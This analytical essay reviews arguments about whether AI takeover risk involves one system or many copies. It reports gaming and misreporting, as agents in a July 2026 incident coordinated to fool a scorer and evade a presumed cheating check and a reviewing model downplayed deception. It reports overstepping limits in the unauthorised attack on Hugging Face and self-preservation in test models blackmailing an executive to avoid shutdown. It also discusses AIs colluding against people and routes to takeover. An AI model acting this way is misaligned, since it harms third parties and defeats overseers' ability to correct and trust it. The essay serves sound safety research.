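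Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million such copies could do the work of 10 to 100 million people, as long as they didn't have to wait for the physical world or slower software.

Karnofsky wanted to show that AI could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people. He considered the objection that rival companies and governments would all have AI, so that none could bring down civilisation. He replied that this balance of power would not help if the AI systems coordinated against humans, because the contest would then be between all the AI and all the people. But he assumed this coordination for the sake of argument, and calculating the number of copies gives no reason to think they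 would act together.

### Alex

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022) describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do almost any work that can be done on a computer. Magma rewards Alex according to how people rate the results, but the raters make mistakes and sometimes prefer work that looks good to work that is good. Training therefore teaches Alex to work out what the raters want to see. As long as Magma can still correct or retrain it, Alex does best by behaving well whatever its goals are, so Magma can learn little about those goals from good behaviour in the laboratory.

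Magma then deploys many copies to do research. They speed up science and AI development until people can no longer follow most of what is happening. Eventually the copies could take control of their own hardware and ratings, and would then no longer have a reason to behave well.

In Christiano's story of cascading failure, many different systems turn against people at about the same time, which looked like a weak assumption. It is more plausible for copies of Alex, because they all have the same reason to behave well and lose it together. Cotra presented this outcome as conditional on Magma racing its competitors and taking only basic precautions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, also relies on large numbers of copies of one model.

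### Aligned or misaligned together

Evan Hubinger had made a more general argument in December 2020. He thought researchers focused too much on the speed of takeoff and too little on its homogeneity, meaning how similar the deployed systems are, especially in whether they are aligned. A slow takeoff with many competing organisations could still be homogeneous.

He expected this mainly because training a model costs far more than copying it. Most organisations would license the first advanced AI. Even if AI took the form of many specialised services, as Drexler described, they would mostly be one model fine-tuned (trained a little further) for different jobs. A government that didn't trust a foreign model would probably train its own using the method that had already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build its successors,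 which would tend to inherit its faults. By the time more reckless developers could afford a comparable system, the leaders would be far ahead.

Suppose ten developers each have a 10 percent chance of producing a misaligned system. If their results are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one system is misaligned, but almost no chance that all ten are. If they all use the same model, there is a 90 percent chance that every system is aligned and a 10 percent chance that none is. Whether independent systems or a shared model would be safer depends on how much harm one misaligned system can do among nine aligned ones. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption suggests that people could survive a mix of aligned and misaligned systems, but if all ten were misaligned, people would have no aligned AI to help them.

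Hubinger also thought similar systems would cooperate easily and that people might get no warning of deception. A deceptive AI on its own may have to act before its developer replaces it or a rival makes a move, but it can wait if its successor will have the same goals. In a sudden takeoff, the alignment of the first advanced system is important because nobody catches up with that system. Hubinger concluded that it is about as important in his scenario, because everyone else copies the first system.

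### What fine-tuning changes

Rohin Shah objected that calling systems "homogeneous" is not very useful without saying in what respect. He expected systems to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data, and he thought alignment would depend a good deal on fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning only shows it which task to do. He thought such a model would either be trying to do the tasks people give it or be pursuing something else, and he didn't expect fine-tuning to change which. Shah still expected most systems to end up aligned, though his reason was that people would work to align them.

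Later experiments support parts of both views. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Training on one narrow task had clearly done more than point the model to that task, as Shah expected. But few companies would train a product on deliberately insecure code, so we can't infer from this result how often ordinary fine-tuning makes two versions of a model differ in this way.

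*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for the inheritance that Hubinger described. The researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the second model came from a different base model. A trait can therefore pass between related models through data that looks harmless to a person checking it.

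### Identical agents with separate interests

Shah also doubted that similar systems would cooperate easily, since humans are very similar to one another and still fight. Even two identical AI systems can have indexical goals, meaning goals that each system has for itself. Two copies that each want "my task to succeed" want different things, just as two people who both want to win a race do.

Hubinger agreed that copies working for different users would have preferences of this kind. But he thought most of the danger in bargaining came from misaligned AI facing people who had aligned AI, and in a homogeneous world aligned and misaligned AI wouldn't exist at the same time. He expected people with AI assistants to be less willing to carry out extreme threats against one another. Another participant pointed out that similarity may help a system check that another will keep its promises, but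 also that it will carry out its threats.

Copies therefore behave like a single agent only under certain conditions:

| | More like one agent | More like many |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | All want the same outcome, whichever copy brings it about | Each wants success for itself or its own user |
| Information | What one learns, the others soon know | Each knows only its own task and history |
| Trust | Each can rely on a message from another copy | A message may be false or come from an impostor |

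Shared training does not by itself settle any of these questions. It may give every copy the same kind of goal, but a goal such as "pass my test" refers to a different test for each copy.

A copy's willingness to sacrifice itself is some evidence about its goals, but only if it has something to lose. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing its own test. It could run an experiment that would certainly make it fail, but would raise the chance of passing by d for each of n other agents. An agent that cares equally about every copy's success will run the experiment if

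n × d > p

With 500 other agents and a gain of 0.1 percentage points each, the left side is 0.5. If p is 0.3, this agent sacrifices itself, but one that cares only about its own test refuses. If p is already zero, an agent loses nothing by sacrificing itself, so even a selfish one might agree.

### Whether people would get a warning

Shah's other objection was that AI systems would need a sudden jump in their abilities as a group to go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a perfectly coordinated betrayal. He thought the usual arguments against such jumps in a single system applied just as well to a group.

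Another participant answered with the example of a mutiny. Sailors planning one keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may get no warning even though their strength and discontent have grown gradually. AI systems could similarly become good at judging their chances before they could win. Shah accepted that the first attempt to take over the world might succeed. But people deceive one another over small things all the time, and he saw no reason why AI systems wouldn't also be caught at it.

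He estimated the chance of various warnings, assuming that abilities grew without jumps and that capable AI was already doing a lot of work before anyone had solved the problem. He gave 95 percent to minor deceptions that did some damage, 90 percent to something comparable to a crime such as embezzlement, 60 percent to a major disaster, and 20 percent to a failed attempt to take over the world. Hubinger expected that by default there would be no warning of deception, but he counted only obvious real-world harm from a deployed model.

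### 1,200 agents on a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone, on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The test makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

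Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra (who wrote the Alex story) work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The attack therefore involved hundreds of running copies, but mainly two models and one developer.

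The agents had separate tasks, but a general way to fool the automatic scorer would help all of them. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer and 21 as aiming to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check these labels closely. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

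Some agents also gave up their own chances to help the group by trying experiments likely to end their runs. But many of these volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they are close to the case where p is zero. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Agents that thought they could still pass were sometimes more careful, because they still cared about their own success too. The agent that first proposed planting tripwires to learn about the scorer removed its own shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

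Information spread quickly among the agents, including a mistaken belief about the scoring. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answer to every task. They didn't submit the answers because they had read the research paper describing the test and believed the scorer would search their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting what they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get past the check they thought existed.

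Trust was the weakest of the three conditions. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted, and a second agent worried that messages might come from an impostor. At least 19 agents then adopted cryptographic signatures so that readers could check who wrote a message, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. Agents also made rules for holding or vetoing one another's plans, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead, and others overwrote shared work that someone had asked them to leave alone. The agents still needed the rules and institutions that cooperative AI researchers study, even though they were copies of the same model.

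The agents were still organised enough to do things that Wijk and colleagues thought a single agent of similar ability could not have done, even if it ran for a long time. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

### The agents that did not join

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined in. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking.

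About 500 of the 1,200 agents never took part, but they can't all be counted as refusals because some runs ended before the attack. At most about 50 of them were among the 533 agents on the board in time to join. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined outright because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering, and the agent that proposed it dropped the plan. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

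Copies of the same model did not all behave identically, but the exceptions made little difference to the outcome. More than 90 percent of the 1,200 agents already talking to one another on the board joined the attack, but those 1,200 were only a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

It is harder to say how much of the agreement came from the agents being copies of one model. They were given the same test, many had the same problem, and they read one another's messages. An OpenAI researcher also said they had been trained to collaborate in some settings. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined too, and investigators have reported similar message boards among other companies' agents. Researchers could test the effect fairly by putting different models on the same board and comparing how many of each joined.

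One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Shah's expectation has held up better than Hubinger's on the narrow question of whether a nearly uniform group of AI systems would do visible harm before it could win. But Hubinger was thinking of systems that hide their goals from people and wait. The July agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive humans. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what more patient systems would do.

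### Using copies to check copies

Drexler's AI critics are much less useful if they tend to miss the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models tended to make the same errors even when different companies had built them. A rival company's model may therefore be a less independent checker than it seems.

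The Hugging Face investigators had the same difficulty. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. It often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the copy reviewing it did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to look again, said the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule out that it had misled them.

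## Why single-system framings lasted after 2020

By January 2026, researchers had spent years writing about AI services, interacting agents and automated economies. Yet in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) still described the standard story as one in which a single AI improves itself, outgrows all the others and gets all the power. He associated this story with Yudkowsky and with LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate takes place.

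People keep the single-system framing for different reasons. Some forecast that one project will pull ahead. Others expect many AI systems at first, but think these will cooperate so closely that humans in effect face a single opponent. Many researchers think it sensible to make one system safe before working on several. An argument against one of these positions may not apply to the others.

### A state, a company or a few people

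In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that one state could gain a decisive lead. He argued that AI would soon automate AI research and produce about a decade of progress in a year, so a country only months ahead at that point might have an overwhelming military advantage. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology defeated Iraq with very few losses of its own. He wanted the United States and its democratic allies to have this lead, and he expected the American government to take charge of the main AI project by about 2027 or 2028.

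Aschenbrenner also complained that AI companies guarded their secrets badly. His forecast depends heavily on good security, because the lead lasts only until a rival steals the model.

In *AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the world in AI. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, steals one of its models and stays about two months behind. The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs are both misaligned. They make a deal and design a joint successor, which later kills nearly everyone. In the other, the American government transfers computing power from OpenBrain's domestic competitors to OpenBrain, raising the company's share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. A small committee of officials and executives ends up directing the most powerful AI.

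A lead in software eventually has to become physical power. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories, much as governments converted factories in wartime. If building that economy took several years instead, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere.

Tom Davidson has studied how a few people could use AI to seize power. He describes three main routes in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025). Plotters could take over an existing army, a private group could build its own automated force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on the office. All three become easier once machines can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Someone could also give the AI a secret loyalty during its development,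 which would be hard to detect.

These forecasts put quite different powers at the top:

| Forecast | Who pulls ahead | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | The United States and its allies | A state or an alliance |
| AI 2027, first ending | A company, closely followed by a rival | An AI that two other AIs designed |
| AI 2027, second ending | The same company, with government help | A small committee |
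| AI-enabled coups | Officers, a private group or an elected leader | One person or a small group |

A coup gives its leaders control of one country, which isn't a singleton in Bostrom's sense unless that country can also dominate the others. The leaders may also lose power to the AI they used. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who seize power this way have to trust the AI and can't easily use other humans to control it. If the AI is misaligned, the coup has made it much easier for the AI to take power itself.

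*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) gives reasons to expect several powers rather than one. Millidge thinks extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and hardware limits slow any attempt to grow. An AI with only a narrow lead would therefore be unlikely to pull far ahead before its rivals caught up, and weaker powers could form coalitions against it. These are good reasons to doubt that self-improvement alone will produce one winner, but they are much weaker against the second ending of *AI 2027*, in which a government widens the lead by giving one company its competitors' computers. Politics could produce a single power even if the technology advanced smoothly and every company kept pace.

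Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still expect an AI to win. Their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a story about a single superintelligent AI called Sable. In the book's online supplement, under *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they explain that the choice of a single AI is partly a forecast. They note that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, and ChatGPT each had almost no peers when they appeared. They also repeat Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction, in which a tiny difference decides whether the reaction dies out or explodes.

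ChatGPT seems a weak example because, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, other developers already had similar systems and later caught up. OpenAI's early lead won it customers but didn't enable it to stop other developers. The comparison with a nuclear reaction avoids this problem only if there is a threshold that ChatGPT didn't cross. Yudkowsky and Soares think there probably is one, but they say their argument doesn't need it.

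### From many AIs to one bargain

Yudkowsky had already argued in June 2022 that having more AI systems would not save anyone. Two items in *AGI Ruin*, his numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everybody, concern worlds with many AIs. In one, 20 superintelligent systems with different goals share the world with humanity. He expects these systems to cooperate with each other but not with people, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't take part in its agreements.

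The other item is about plans to set AI systems against each other, such as Drexler's use of AI critics. Suppose an AI with a secret goal of making staples designs some nanotechnology, and an AI with a secret goal of making paperclips has to check the design. The designer doesn't need to know the checker's goal. It can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design, and a checker that can verify this commitment does better by approving.

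In the supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky set out a fuller version under *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Several AIs of similar ability exist, and none of them cares about people.
2. Conflict between them would waste resources that all of them want, so they have reason to make a deal.
3. They can make the deal reliable by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly building another AI to represent them all.
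4. People can't take part, because they can't tell a trustworthy mind from one that will cheat them.
5. People can't put up much of a fight either, so the AIs gain nothing by giving them a share.

An AI that robbed people wouldn't necessarily alarm other AIs, just as someone who watches a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer will steal from the neighbours.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion without requiring the AIs to read each other's minds. It compares them to two industrial nations that arrive to colonise a tribe's land. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, so a clever member of the tribe tries to play them off against each other. But the nations meet and understand each other much better than either does with the tribe. Each uses the tribe's offer to win concessions from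 the other, and eventually they make a deal worth more to both than anything the tribe could propose. AIs that negotiate thousands of times faster than people would have an even greater advantage.

### What could stop the bargain

For AIs to bargain with each other, each has to believe the others will keep their promises. Yudkowsky says his example excludes human-level intelligences because it needs a checker that can verify the designer's commitment. AI might therefore become very useful, and dangerous in other ways, years before it can make bargains this reliable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to improvise signatures to find out who had written a message. The blogger Sean Goedecke discusses a model that found a reason to cooperate that served its own task, and he takes this as a sign that current models don't cooperate by default or treat other copies' tasks as their own.

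The AIs also have to agree on terms. In the "common-sense case", they could build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here each U is a numerical score for how well the world meets one AI's goals, and each w is the weight given to those goals. This formula doesn't guarantee each AI a share. Suppose one AI scores the world by its number of paperclips and the other by its number of staples, with equal weights. If staples take less metal, the successor makes only staples, because that gives the highest total, so the paperclip AI would refuse the deal. The two could instead bargain over fixed shares of the metal, but they might disagree about what is fair. Superintelligent systems would probably agree eventually, though nobody has shown that they would always do so before a conflict.

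People might also buy an informer. Suppose 20 equally strong AIs plan to seize everything and divide it equally, and each cares only about how much it gets. The plan succeeds with probability q, and the plotters get nothing if it fails. People promise a share s of the world's resources to any AI that exposes the plot, and an AI thinks there is a probability c that they will be able and willing to pay. Informing is the better choice if

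c × s > q / 20

If the plan has an even chance of success, joining it is worth 2.5 percent of the total to the AI. A promise of 5 percent for informing, with a 60 percent chance of being kept, is worth 3 percent, so the AI informs. With more plotters, each one's share would be smaller, so a smaller promise would be enough to persuade one to inform.

But the plan's chance of success and people's chance of being able to pay informers both depend on how powerful the AIs are. If those chances are 95 percent and 10 percent, joining the plan is worth 4.75 percent to an AI and informing is worth 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* with a few children who govern a city of sociopaths and reward informers from a treasure chest. The children probably lose power once the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.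 Rewards may therefore work for a while, and they are worth having if people use that time to find something more durable.

A commenter on the "common-sense case" objected that it leaves out partly aligned AIs. Misaligned AIs have little in common, the commenter argued, whereas partly aligned ones all care about people to some extent, which gives them a natural basis for an alliance with humanity. The commenter compared them to the Allies in the Second World War, and the misaligned AIs to the Axis powers, which would probably have turned on each other if they had won. The objection is strong if different developers succeed at alignment to different degrees, but it fails if the AIs are so alike that they all share the same fault.

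Other writers hope that AIs would protect human property for their own reasons. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Assadi proposes that AIs should be free to earn wages, own property and make contracts. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein had made a similar proposal, but in theirs AIs still want to employ people for jobs such as maintaining data centres. AIs would lose that reason to respect human property in Kokotajlo's robot economy. Assadi's version doesn't rely on it, so it requires AIs to have another.

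Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and they expect the human residents to end up with the power anyway. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to *AGI Ruin*, gives a more hopeful example. Cats can't negotiate a treaty, but they get people to feed them, stroke them and often provide medical care. The examples conflict less than they seem to, because people look after cats mostly out of affection, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an alliance of AIs might leave something for humans if one member already cared about them.

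### Whether a coalition counts as one actor

Whether this argument predicts one AI or many depends on what somebody counts. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise the problem and use "a single AI" for any amount of machinery that "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". A million copies that work towards the same end count as one AI on this definition. Twenty AIs with different goals may go from many to one in stages:

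| What the 20 AIs do | Independent sets of goals | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Compete | 20 | No |
| Make a treaty that no member or outsider can break | 20 | Yes |
| Hand everything to a joint successor | 1 | Yes |

The treaty is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though its members have different goals. People who agree about every event in that world might still call it multipolar if they count goals, or unipolar if they count governments. The difference hardly matters to people shut out of the treaty.

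Whether the 20 AIs have merged yet matters for research. While they still have separate goals, people may be able to prevent the treaty, delay it or secure a place in it, for example by keeping the systems apart or rewarding informers. After a joint successor has taken over, people can only try to influence its values, and it may be too late to change those. Millidge distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems from a "fully diluted" world with an enormous number. A merger looks easier in an oligopoly because fewer parties have to agree and fewer can reveal the plan.

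### One system as a first step

The "common-sense case" also contains an argument for working on one system first. On this view, a plan for many AIs assumes that the problem of aligning one is already solved. People consider playing AIs against each other because they can't tell whether any of them shares human values. If they could tell, they could build an aligned AI directly and wouldn't need the scheme.

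That claim goes too far. A critic that reliably finds faults in a design is useful even if nobody knows how to write down human values, and finding faults may be the easier task. But the critic still has to do its job instead of pursuing something else, so the plan depends on at least some success with individual systems. Christiano defended a more modest version of the claim when he told Critch that people with aligned AI would be much better placed to deal with the remaining problems.

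MIRI describes the technical work in similar terms in *The Problem*, its August 2025 introduction to the danger of extinction. It divides alignment into choosing the right goal (outer alignment) and getting any particular goal into the system (inner alignment). A developer would face both difficulties even if no other AI existed. MIRI cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment as evidence that models can deceive the people testing them. Anthropic trained a model with secret instructions, and the model concealed them during evaluations.

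Many safety tests still examine one model at a time. For *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic researchers gave each of 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In the best-known version, the emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down later that day. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other options, and they knew of no case of this in real use.

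When a test has one model, researchers can change a single detail, such as the threat of replacement, and see what difference it makes. But the test contains no other AI that might join a blackmail attempt, object to it or warn somebody. The July 2026 attack depended on what agents told one another, so testing each agent alone could easily have missed it.

Critch agrees that individual systems need aligning, but he objects to treating that work as a neutral first step. He scored preference learning low because he expected companies to use it mainly to understand customers well enough to sell them things. Better methods for aligning one system would bring more AI products to market sooner, leaving less time to prepare for how they interact.

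This is a reason to study single models and groups of models at the same time. It doesn't show that research on one model is mistaken, and if a model is dangerous by itself, adding more is unlikely to help. Assuming a single system causes trouble mainly when people forget that it is a simplification, for example by treating a good result for one agent as a result for a whole market of agents.

Single-system framings also make stories simpler. Yudkowsky and Soares say they gave Sable, the AI in their story, no equals partly because a story about rival AIs would be harder to write and full of distracting politics. They don't think the choice affects the ending much, but that is true only if the rivals would reach the kind of bargain they expect.

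### The complaint that one winner is too popular

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technology, complains that most scenarios in which powerful AI arrives within a few years end with a single power. In the hopeful scenarios, AI companies work closely with a government or come under its control. In the others, one AI escapes and takes over. People often consider a single power more likely and also safer, because a world of many powers could give thousands of groups the means to make a biological weapon.

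The essay accepts this danger but argues that people have examined the risks of a single winner much less. A central authority could permanently impose values that most of the world rejects. The prospect of ultimate power would attract ruthless people and reward them for fighting for it. One organisation would also have fewer outsiders testing its AI than a world of competing developers, so a deceptive system would be more likely to go unnoticed. The essay offers seL4 as an example of a safer pattern. This small piece of operating-system software gives each component access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't get the rest.

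The complaint is fair, but it concerns which outcome people should want, and a bad outcome can still be the most likely one. The essay doesn't claim that a multipolar outcome is more probable. Its historical evidence is also limited. It associates unipolar government with totalitarianism and genocide, but no government has yet ruled the whole world, so the evidence has to come from individual states that had neighbours.

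The danger of a first strike does affect the forecast, because rival states have nuclear weapons and may not wait for a leader to finish. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* warns that states facing permanent dominance by a rival may decide that crippling its AI projects is their safest remaining option. A visible lead could therefore provoke an attack that ends it, and rivals are more tempted to attack if they believe the winner will take everything. The paper proposes an international organisation to control computing resources, but this organisation, like Drexler's worldwide defences, could itself come close to being a singleton.

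## How large the shift was, by surveys and literature counts

Researchers' forecasts appear to have moved further from a single dominant AI than their technical work has. In a 2020 survey of people working on AI safety and governance, 69 percent said they considered the classic story of one AI taking over the world less likely than they had when they entered the field. In a broad review of technical AI safety in 2025, only about 3 to 8 percent of the publications focused primarily on multiple agents, depending on what counts. Both figures are indirect evidence, because neither source was designed to measure how many powerful systems researchers assume.

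### What observers noticed in 2019

By 2019 people inside the field could see that its arguments were changing. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) started from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he took to argue that the danger comes from the alignment problem, that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, and that a catastrophe is therefore likely. Christiano and Grace had since dropped the claim of a sudden jump but still saw the alignment problem as the source of the danger. Other writers worried instead that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would wear away human values.

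Dropping the assumption of a sudden jump weakened the case for a single dominant system, but none of these changes is itself a change in the assumed number of systems. Adamczewski also found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that it wasn't always clear which argument motivated people.

Some readers thought his account was too simple. One said it left out people who thought a sudden jump less likely than not, but likely enough to prepare for, and suspected there were many of them. A researcher in this group could have changed topics between 2014 and 2019 while still putting the chance at 20 percent. Another reader pointed out that some early worries, such as whether an AI would keep its values while rewriting itself, never depended on sudden growth. Some newer worries do depend on it, because countries have more reason to race if they expect the winner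 to gain a large advantage.

Richard Ngo had noticed the same variety at a conference in January 2019, where people gave very different reasons for working on AI safety. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he sorted these into six arguments. He didn't classify them by the number of AI systems, but most of them turn out not to need more than one:

| Ngo's argument, in brief | Powerful AI systems it needs |
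|---|---|
| An AI that maximises the wrong goal improves very quickly and seizes control | One |
| Nobody knows how to give an AI the goal its designers intend | One is enough |
| AI built with ordinary methods comes to run the economy, and competition stops people correcting it | Many |
| No person or group could safely hold absolute power over the long term | One is enough |
| People misuse AI, or cause a disaster with it by accident | Any number |
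| AI will have enormous effects, so it is worth trying to influence them | Any number |

Ngo placed conflict between aligned agents under the third argument, and cooperative AI researchers later took up this problem. He also speculated that the presence of other agents could make it harder to align even one. For example, an AI might try to work out what its user would want if it didn't manipulate them, but this is a poor guide to the user's values if a different AI would manipulate them instead.

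In the discussion that followed, Ngo said he thought a larger share of safety researchers now expected a slow takeoff, though he called himself a newcomer with a limited view of the field's history. Wei Dai objected that the early focus on creating a singleton didn't come only from expecting a fast takeoff. He said he and others had also feared that competition among many powers would end badly whatever anyone did. If he is right, some early researchers had already considered a world of many powers and wanted a single one because they thought it safer, so their goal depended only partly on how fast they expected takeoff to be.

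Ngo later decided that the first three arguments, and a strong form of the sixth, were parts of one core argument. Counts of the field's arguments, or of the new ones, therefore depend heavily on who divides them up.

### What researchers said in 2020

Earlier surveys had mostly asked AI experts in general how likely a catastrophe was. Scott Alexander describes two of them, with 550 and 1,634 people, in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked people in AI safety and governance what form a catastrophe would take. It was sent to 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Respondents were told to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and to give the probability that it had happened in each of several ways.

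In the first scenario, "Superintelligence", a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two others, from Christiano's "What failure looks like", involve many AIs, which pursue easily measured targets in one scenario, and seek influence and then fail catastrophically in the other. The remaining choices were war, deliberate misuse and "other".

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for "other" it was 20 percent. The mean for each named scenario was between 15 and 18 percent. Because means can be added, unlike medians, they show that Christiano's two scenarios together received roughly twice as much probability as the single-AI scenario. Individual answers varied widely. The middle half of respondents gave the single-AI scenario between 5 and 20 percent, while at least one gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents also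 had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The 69 percent who had lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario were comparing their view in 2020 with the one they held in their first year in the field. This is the most direct evidence that forecasts changed, but it relies on respondents' memory, and the published summary doesn't say how large the reductions were. Clarke and colleagues also warned that respondents might have lowered their estimates because they had come to think other disasters were more likely to happen first, without becoming more sceptical of a fast takeoff.

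That could happen if respondents were thinking about shares of the total risk, as in the main questions. Suppose a researcher once gave an 8 percent chance to a takeover by a single AI and a 2 percent chance to all other AI catastrophes, so that the takeover made up 80 percent of the risk. She later learns of new dangers and raises the chance of the other catastrophes to 12 percent. The takeover's share falls to 40 percent, although she thinks it is as likely as before.

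The single-AI scenario also combines several claims. A respondent could rate it lower because they expected slower progress, more systems or friendlier goals. No named scenario would have fitted someone who shared Kokotajlo's view that a gradual takeoff could still have one winner. Burden and colleagues pair speed and number in the same way in their history of the field. Of the four prominent scenarios they describe, two have a single AI that improves rapidly and two have many AIs that improve gradually. As long as people discuss speed and number together, it is hard to tell from a survey which one they have changed their minds about.

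Readers of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also found a problem with its definition of a catastrophe due to AI, which covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. This could include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. The researchers said they had meant to include such cases but should have explained this in the instructions. They advised people to treat the results only as signposts.

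The 75 respondents may also differ from the 60 people who didn't reply. They answered before Critch published the production web scenario and before ChatGPT was released, so the survey can't show what researchers believed in 2025.

These forecasts are even harder to turn into research priorities. In 2023 a reader matched each scenario with a research field and calculated that work on cooperation would be about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this. He said that scenarios and fields don't correspond one to one, and that some kinds of cooperation would reduce the risk of both catastrophic misalignment and war.

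### Ten accounts of catastrophe

*Threat Model Literature Review*, by DeepMind's AGI safety team (November 2022), reviews ten threat models, or accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. It sorts them partly by the path to disaster. In eight, a misaligned AI seeks power. In the other two, Critch's production web and the first part of "What failure looks like", the danger comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

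More than two of the ten threat models assume many systems. The eight power-seeking accounts include Cotra's story about Alex and Christiano's cascade of failures, both of which involve many running systems. In a companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the team said it expected several AI systems in all realistic threat models.

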